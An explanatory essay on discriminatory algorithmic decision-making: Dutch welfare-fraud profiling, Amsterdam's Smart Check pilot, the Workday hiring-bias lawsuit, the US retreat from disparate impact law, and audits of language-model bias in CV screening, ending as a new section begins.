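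- *A stronger Ombudsman.* A 2025 act requires agencies to assist the Ombudsman's investigations and gives the office more access to their records.
- *Disclosure of automation.* From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They will not have to explain how the programs work.

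Kyrou thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle the case. Carney is less confident, and a later failure supports his doubts. From April 2022 another system cancelled or suspended unemployment payments in ways that did not match the law, and the new tribunal did not detect the problem.

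The government rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The 2015 proposal that failed to mention averaging was a Cabinet document, so officials could still withhold a document with a similar omission.

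## Fraud detection in Dutch welfare: nationality, risk profiles and equal treatment

Robodebt applied one faulty formula to everyone, whereas the Dutch tax authority's software treated people unequally from the start. Parents who claimed childcare benefit were more likely to be checked if they were not Dutch citizens. A parent who had made a small mistake could then lose the whole benefit, and officials and judges upheld that rule for years. The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare-fraud model that would select people fairly, but abandoned it after testing it on real applicants.

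### How the tax authority chose whom to check

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, before anyone has checked the claim, and takes back any excess later. Criminals exploited this. In the best-known case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians wanted tougher checks, and in 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model". As the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explained in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report of July 2020, the model worked like this:

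1. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The result was a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery.
3. Each month the software added up the points for every application and converted them into a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores by hand. They could hold back payment and ask for documents.

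One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard of May 2018, every applicant who was not a Dutch citizen scored nine points higher than an otherwise identical applicant who was, though this alone was not enough for a high score.

The regulator found that the model did not penalise dual nationality, although news reports often say it did, because it counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. The tax authority still broke the law by storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need to know.

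Employees also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. In January 2014 they requested data on every Ghanaian who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013, and a month later they did the same for Bulgarians who had applied between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. Their analysis of the Ghanaian data found no link between nationality and abuse.

The staff who checked the high-scoring applications could not see which indicators had raised the score. This may have kept some of them from holding an applicant's nationality against her, but it also meant they could not tell her what she needed to explain. The regulator still held that Article 22 of the GDPR did not cover the model, because a person reviewed each selected application.

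### Small errors and full repayment

In a hypothetical case, a nursery charges €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and the mother should pay €2,000. She can prove payment of only €1,500. A proportionate rule would recognise €11,500 of the €12,000 in costs and reduce her benefit to €9,583, so she would owe €417. The tax authority instead held that a parent who could not prove the full cost had no right to any benefit, so she would owe €10,000, 24 times as much.

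Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) traces this severity to social security law. The authorities applied that law's harsh enforcement and penalties to childcare benefit after the benefit was introduced in 2005. They also refused payment plans to parents who they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

Many parents appealed, but for most of the 2010s the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved. Parliament had not changed the rule in the meantime, so judges could have read it more leniently earlier.

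In 2017 the national ombudsman had already called the authority's approach disproportionately harsh. The same year an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards about 300 families who used one childcare agency and should compensate them. Managers set her advice aside. The government in the Robodebt case also had competent legal advice and did not follow it.

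Human involvement did not protect these families, because nearly everyone who could have decided otherwise applied the same harsh rule. Officials reviewed their files and judges heard their appeals, which is more human involvement than most people in an automated system get.

The rule also made unequal selection much more harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents, and 50 in each group have made a small error. If the authority randomly checks 10 percent of the Dutch parents and 20 percent of the non-Dutch parents, it will find about 5 errors in the Dutch group and 10 in the non-Dutch group. Twice as many non-Dutch families will lose their whole benefit, although both groups were equally careful.

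### Inquiries, fines and compensation

A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reached similar conclusions in 2024.

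In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for storing second nationalities and for using nationality in the risk model and in fraud searches. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of 270,000 people whom the tax office suspected of fraud, often wrongly. The fines were mostly symbolic because one part of the state was paying another.

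The number of victims is still in dispute. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation. According to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, officials had assessed every application by the end of 2025. Every recognised victim received at least €30,000. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that compensation averaged about €40,400 and totalled more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

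Many of these parents may not have been victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back. According to NRC, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

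Parents with larger losses can claim more in two ways, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They can use a ministry website, which can produce an offer within a month, or go to a foundation, where they tell their story to someone. The foundation takes about three times as long, yet four in five parents choose it. It completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete 675 for everyone to have an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, who became state secretary in 2024, is now responsible for speeding this up.

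The state's liability may still grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). Eight days later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling on behalf of three parliamentary parties (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

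### Four questions about nationality

To decide whether the model discriminated, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked four questions based on human rights treaties and the Dutch constitution.

The first step was to establish whether Dutch and non-Dutch parents were comparable. They were, because they had all applied for the same benefit. A Polish mother registered in Utrecht has the same right to it as her Dutch neighbour, but the model gave her the same extra points as someone living in the country illegally. The tax authority could have replied that some foreigners have no right to the benefit, which is true, but that does not justify her extra points.

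The model treated Dutch and non-Dutch parents differently because it gave points for not being Dutch. This put non-Dutch parents at a disadvantage, since they were more likely to face a manual check, and even an honest parent could then have to wait for her money.

The remaining question was whether the authority had an objective justification. Preventing incorrect payments is a legitimate aim, and the authority said the indicator had helped to predict errors until mid-2018. But suppose that 6 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 4 percent of Dutch applicants made errors (invented figures). Nationality would then improve the predictions, and 94 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants would still face extra suspicion despite having made no errors.

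The regulator rejected the justification because a milder method was available. The model could have used one indicator for everyone with a basic right to the benefit: Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. This would have predicted entitlement more accurately and depended less on nationality. The authority could not prove, as it was required to, that it needed the cruder indicator.

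The regulator required "very weighty reasons" to justify the searches on Ghanaians and Bulgarians. This is the stricter standard that the European Court of Human Rights applies to differences based on nationality. The regulator considered these searches suspect because each targeted a single nationality rather than all applicants of non-Dutch origin. It applied a less strict standard to the model, which did not single out one nationality, but the model still failed to meet it.

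The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. This matters legally because the EU's racial equality directive allows almost no justification for direct racial discrimination. The directive does not cover differences based on nationality as such, so a government can try to justify selecting people by nationality.

### If the model had used postcodes

Removing nationality from the model would not have guaranteed equal treatment. Suppose the model gave extra points for living in certain postcodes, and 60 percent of families with a migration background lived there, compared with 15 percent of other families (invented figures). The same rule would apply to everyone, but families with a migration background would be four times as likely to get the extra points.

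This would normally be treated as a case of indirect discrimination. A parent would first have to show that the rule particularly disadvantaged people of her ethnic origin, which requires figures for her group and for others. The authority would then have to show that the postcodes helped to find errors, that no less harmful indicator would work about as well, and that the gain was worth the harm. If the postcodes predicted errors only because inspectors had previously concentrated on those streets, the authority would fail to show that they helped to find errors.

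Selecting people by postcode could also be direct discrimination. In 2015 the CJEU considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. So if officials chose the postcodes because migrants lived there, they could not defend the choice by saying that the model contained no ethnic data.

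A human check after the selection does little to remove these risks. In *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers the risks of discrimination largely similar whether software decides alone or only advises a person.

### The SyRI judgment

A parent can use these tests only if someone knows which indicators the model contains. Secrecy about the indicators was the central problem with SyRI ("system risk indication"), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked many public bodies' data on subjects such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and reported people who might deserve investigation. The state did not publish the indicators or the risk model, and it did not automatically tell people that they had been reported.

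On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate because it did not know how the system worked. For the same reason, people could not defend themselves against a report. The government did not appeal.

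The court noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which created a risk of bias against poor people and migrants, and that nobody could check whether the risk had been dealt with. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. Officials examined SyRI's results before acting on them, but the court did not consider that enough. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin justices permitted a secret formula because a judge would make the final decision.

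### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a higher share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

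The developers avoided many earlier mistakes. They used a type of model whose workings people can follow, with 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after that: one employee confirmed that the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

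The city also consulted widely, according to the Pulitzer Center. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents people on welfare, did not. The council's objections led the city to drop age and several other facts from the model. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

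### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
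| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. When the groups differ like this, no useful but imperfect model can equalise all the measures, for the reason Chouldechova proved in the dispute over COMPAS. The 60 and 47 percent figures depend on the judgement of city employees, who may have been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants.

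The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do the most harm and it wanted each group to bear that burden equally.

This is a reasonable choice, but it can be unfair to honest people. Suppose one group of 100 applicants has 60 honest people, another group of 100 has 40, and the model wrongly flags 12 people in each. The same share of each group is wrongly flagged, but an honest person's risk of being flagged is 20 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second.

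### Reweighting the data

Nationality was not among the model's 15 facts, so the bias came from other facts correlated with it. The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the 3,400 past investigations, so that some counted more than others in training.

A common version works as follows (the figures are invented). Of 1,000 past cases, 600 concern people with a Western nationality, and investigators found a problem in 300 of these. The other 400 concern people with a non-Western nationality, with problems in 280. The overall rate is 58 percent. To bring both groups to that rate, the developers multiply each case by a weight:

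| | Problem found | No problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 348/300 = 1.16 | 252/300 = 0.84 |
| Non-Western | 232/280 = 0.83 | 168/120 = 1.40 |

The weights make the model less likely to treat a fact as suspicious merely because it is common among people with a non-Western nationality. The developers need people's nationalities to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use nationality.

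The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. In tests, reweighting nearly eliminated this difference. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and so had the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

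### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding real problems. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost about €535,000.

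The city has not fully updated its entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as "out of use" but still includes the claims that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

Several things probably went wrong. More than half of the cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7 percent of people on welfare. A model trained on such data will flag too many people, and the city could have corrected this with a higher threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting corrects a pattern in old cases, and if new applicants differ from the old ones, the correction can be too strong or affect the wrong people.

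Chance may also explain some of the reversal. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a gap of 22 percent would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Even a model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have answered the question. But testing on real applicants meant investigating more people with a model that might be discriminating against them.

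### The caseworkers' own bias

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When it abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on their judgement. One of the developers called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

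Human bias is harder to measure than a model's. Anyone with the data can run the same 1,600 applications through a model twice, with one fact changed, and compare the results. Caseworkers who saw the same files twice would remember them, and they behave differently when they know someone is testing them. They also leave fewer traces. The regulator could see from the tax authority's scorecards exactly how many points nationality was worth, but an employee had deleted the results of the searches by nationality, so nobody could establish what the authority had done with most of them.

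This is a good argument against treating human selection as the safe option, but it does not justify replacing caseworkers with a model that is no better. A model also applies the same bias to every applicant in the city, while the differing prejudices of individual caseworkers may partly cancel out.

### Ban profiling, draw lots or audit

Amnesty International and some people on welfare want governments to stop using AI for such decisions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, argued that a model that was fair to migrants and to women might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain streets, and that nobody would notice. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts finds the question of a ban difficult. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she argues that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes,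 and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

Even with a ban, someone would still have to choose which files to examine. Checking everyone would treat people equally, but it is expensive and very intrusive. Amsterdam did this until 2007, visiting every applicant at home.

Drawing lots is the other way to give everyone the same chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of 10,000 applications contain serious errors and the city can investigate 700. With a random draw, it would find about 35 of the errors and investigate 665 people needlessly. If caseworkers or a model selected the 700 and were right 40 percent of the time, the city would find 280 errors and investigate 420 people needlessly. Finding 280 by lot would require about 5,600 investigations. Lots are fair to groups, but they subject many more honest people to an investigation for each error found.

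Combining suspicion-based and random selection would keep most of the benefit of targeting. If the city chose 600 cases by suspicion and 100 at random, it would find about 245 errors instead of 280. It would also learn how common errors are in each group, which neither caseworkers nor a model can learn by checking only people they already suspect. After five years it would have 500 randomly chosen files. If caseworkers and a model each judged these files before the investigation, the city could compare their mistakes.

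The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Amsterdam's experience suggests adding a random sample, tests of how the model treats groups that nobody had thought of, such as parents, and a commitment to stop if the model does not perform better than caseworkers. The city did stop, so its safeguards worked in this respect. They might still not win the trust of people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased this group's trust in AI.

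Profiling under audit is the best of these options where checks are necessary and a mistake does little harm, such as when an official asks for a missing document. It is much harder to defend where a flag can lead to a home visit or the loss of a year's benefit. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. People wrongly selected by such a model would only receive a letter about a benefit they could not claim.

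## Workday and automated hiring: discrimination by a shared screening tool

Amsterdam could drop Smart Check because no other city depended on it. Private employers often rent the same screening software from one supplier, so a fault in that software can affect an applicant at many companies. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a Californian software company, and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday answers that the employers made every decision. The lawsuit relies on the law of disparate impact, which federal agencies have been abandoning since April 2025.

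### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could infer his race and age even if the application form didn't ask for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He says that one of the jobs he applied for closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He says he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., when few recruiters are working.

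Mobley's hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that average chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance of an offer was only 1 percent per application, which is plausible for popular jobs, the probability of 100 straight rejections rises to 37 percent. Among millions of users, many people will have a run like Mobley's even without any discrimination.

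### Can a software company be an employer?

American discrimination law binds employers, which the statutes define to include their agents. Workday argued that it only sells software, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that it could be an agent because its customers had allegedly handed over to it a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. As in the UnitedHealth ruling, the court assumed the allegations were true.

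Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product takes no part in choosing. She also asked Workday to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the law covers the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

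Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because even if Workday knew that its tools produced unequal results, that would not show it intended them. Only the disparate impact claims remained.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let other people over 40 join the age claim if Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them after 24 September 2020 and did not recommend them. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Judge Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Some news reports attribute all 1.1 billion rejections to Workday's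 AI, but the court documents do not.

She has mostly ruled against Workday since then. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. In June she held that California's law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

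### "None of the decisions they challenge"

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs now want to represent applicants nationwide in race, sex and disability claims too. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse that request and to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

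Workday says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

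The comparison of employers is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it does not rule out discrimination by the software. Most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, so a tool could cut older people's chances from, for example, 8 to 5 percent without changing what a typical applicant describes. Detecting such an effect would require comparing success rates for older and younger applicants with similar CVs, at employers with and without the feature. The lack of age data makes that difficult, although Lin has suggested using graduation years. It should be easier to establish who was scored, because Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers enabled its AI features and, with their consent, the score one of these features gave an applicant.

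Workday also told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". But under Lin's 2025 ruling, the claim does not depend on the software rejecting applicants automatically. One of Workday's tools compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter with 300 applications may open only those marked "strong". She would then make every decision herself, but without seeing the application of someone the software wrongly labelled "low".

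### How disparate impact works

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act took effect, it began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for better jobs, although neither requirement measured the ability to do them. The rules were the same for everyone and excluded far more Black workers than white ones. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A case proceeds in three steps:

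1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The employer has an easier defence in age cases because it needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

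For the first step, lawyers often start with a guideline that federal agencies issued in 1978. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men for interview and 30 of 100 women:

**30% / 50% = 0.6**

This is below 0.8. The tool would have had to select 40 women to meet the guideline.

The ratio does not show whether the gap arose by chance. With 100 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 trials. If the tool had selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time.

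It does not show the cause either. Perhaps the job requires a licence that 83 of the men and 50 of the women hold, and the tool selects 60 percent of licence holders of either sex, which would produce these rates. The employer would then have to defend the licence requirement, which would be easy for an electrician's job.

A good ratio proves just as little. If a tool selects 50 percent of 10,000 men and 45 percent of 10,000 women for interviews, the ratio is 0.9. But that is 500 fewer women than men, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The guideline was written for single employers, and it is too lenient for a platform that handles hundreds of millions of applications a year.

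### The federal retreat

JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley. A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate impact. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, which includes dropping lawsuits that rely on them.

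The Justice Department supplied a constitutional argument in June 2026, which Knappenberger (2026) describes in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Equality before the law means that an employer must not treat individuals differently because of race.
2. If unequal results create liability whatever the employer's likely intent, employers will watch their racial numbers and adjust their choices to stay safe.
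3. So the EEOC's guidelines push employers to treat individuals differently because of race, which the Constitution forbids.

The department would keep disparate impact only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that tests and background checks are job-related. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, appealed to the same idea of equality when the agency withdrew its old guidelines on affirmative action, saying that every individual "is entitled to equal treatment under the law" (HR Dive, 2026).

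In a published reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders point out that the Supreme Court has for many years applied the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact side by side. The department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that no other justice joined. The majority in that case reconciled the two bans by allowing an employer to act on race to avoid a disparate impact claim only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose the claim.

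The second premise of the department's argument is exaggerated, because an employer with unequal results still wins if its practice is necessary and nobody can offer a better one. But proving this can require an expensive study, and a small company might find it cheaper to adjust its numbers, so the pressure is real. The critics' best evidence is *Griggs* itself, where treating everyone identically preserved the results of open segregation.

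The disagreement matters even more for software. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it marked down women's CVs. It had learned to do this from earlier hiring, without being programmed to. Discrimination would be hard to prove in such a case under a law that requires intent. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination have already failed for this reason.

Other agencies have followed. The Education Department withdrew its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, including the four-fifths rule. Liability under the Civil Rights Act remains, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines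 and the four-fifths rule*. People like Mobley can still sue, but they must find their own lawyers and experts.

The EEOC also voted that day to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the make-up of their workforce, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). Those reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, so they could not have settled the Workday case, but they helped investigators identify employers that deserved a closer look.

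### Audits of language models

Researchers can test a hiring model without the employer's records by giving it CVs that differ only in the name. The results depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models that rank documents by how well they match a text. They combined more than 500 CVs with 120 first names and compared them with more than 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and names associated with Black people in 9 percent. They favoured men's names in 52 percent and women's names in 11 percent. These percentages show how often a difference appeared, not how large it was.

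In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, score about 361,000 fictional CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences changed a candidate's chance of selection by 1 to 3 percentage points.

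In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made a hiring test for language models more realistic by adding a company's description of its culture and telling the models to be very selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably reduce the gap, but changing their internal representation of race and sex reduced it to below 2.5 percent.

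Newer models have replaced most of these, and none of the audits examined Workday's products. But they show that a vendor cannot test a model once and assume the result holds for every customer, because adding a paragraph about company culture can create or reverse a bias.

### People who follow biased advice

Workday's defence would be stronger if recruiters noticed and corrected such biases. Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, a participant saw five CVs and picked three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and membership of student or professional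 groups indicated race.

Participants first chose candidates without advice. In later rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased (at rates based on real models), or severely biased (recommending candidates of only one race).

People chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI favoured either group, people favoured that group too. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its preference in up to about 90 percent of cases. Some were influenced even though they rated the advice as poor or unimportant. People who first took a test of unconscious associations chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job 13 percent more often.

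These participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing to lose by choosing badly, whereas the American bail judges, who had years of experience, often overruled their software. But the experiment may not show automation bias in the usual sense. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. The discrimination lay in the pattern across many choices, each of which was defensible on its own.

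A human final decision is poorly suited to catching this kind of error. A recruiter who compares two good candidates has no reason to reject the software's preference, and she can't see that it also preferred white men in the last 200 cases. More time with each CV would not help much. The employer could have her judge the CVs before she sees the score, and have someone else compare recommendations and decisions across groups every month.

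### Rejected everywhere for the same reason

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman raise an objection to shared tools that does not depend on race, sex or age. Their argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) runs roughly like this:

1. One employer's arbitrary decision usually does an applicant no serious moral wrong. A manager may dislike her choice of font, and she can apply elsewhere.
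2. If many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, the same arbitrary reason counts against her at all of them.
3. She then loses a large share of the opportunities in her field without a good reason.
4. That is a serious wrong, even if she belongs to no protected group.

A calculation shows how much the second premise matters. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers. In one case, each employer uses its own screener, and the screeners' mistakes are independent. In the other, all ten use the same screener, which gives her the same result each time.

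| Chance that a screener wrongly rejects her | Ten independent screeners all reject her | One shared screener rejects her everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |

At a 20 percent error rate, qualified applicants are wrongly rejected from an average of two jobs out of ten, whether employers screen independently or share one tool. An audit that counts only errors would therefore find no difference. But with independent screeners nearly everyone gets a few of the wrong rejections, while with a shared one a fifth of qualified people get all of them.

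The last row shows a limit to the argument. If nearly every recruiter distrusts people with a gap in their employment, ten separate recruiters will also shut out many of them. Recruiters often share prejudices, so their decisions without a common tool may vary much less than the calculation assumes.

The strength of the objection also depends on how widely employers share the tool. Workday says only about one in five of the employers the plaintiffs mention had enabled a disputed feature. If two of the ten employers use the shared screener and the other eight decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is still only about 1 in 2 million at a 20 percent error rate. Workday's tool also compares each CV with a particular job advertisement, so the same person can get different labels for different jobs. The objection would be much stronger in an industry where a few large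 employers all relied on one score.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness. A vendor that had trained ten equally accurate models could assign a different one to each employer. An applicant rejected by six of the models would then pass at about four employers in ten, instead of at all or none. This would reduce accuracy only slightly, but two people with identical CVs could get different results from the same vendor, which equal treatment would normally forbid. Randomness seems justified when the model's choice between applicants is arbitrary. Vendors have to remove racial discrimination, not use randomness to spread it across employers.

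### New York City's audits

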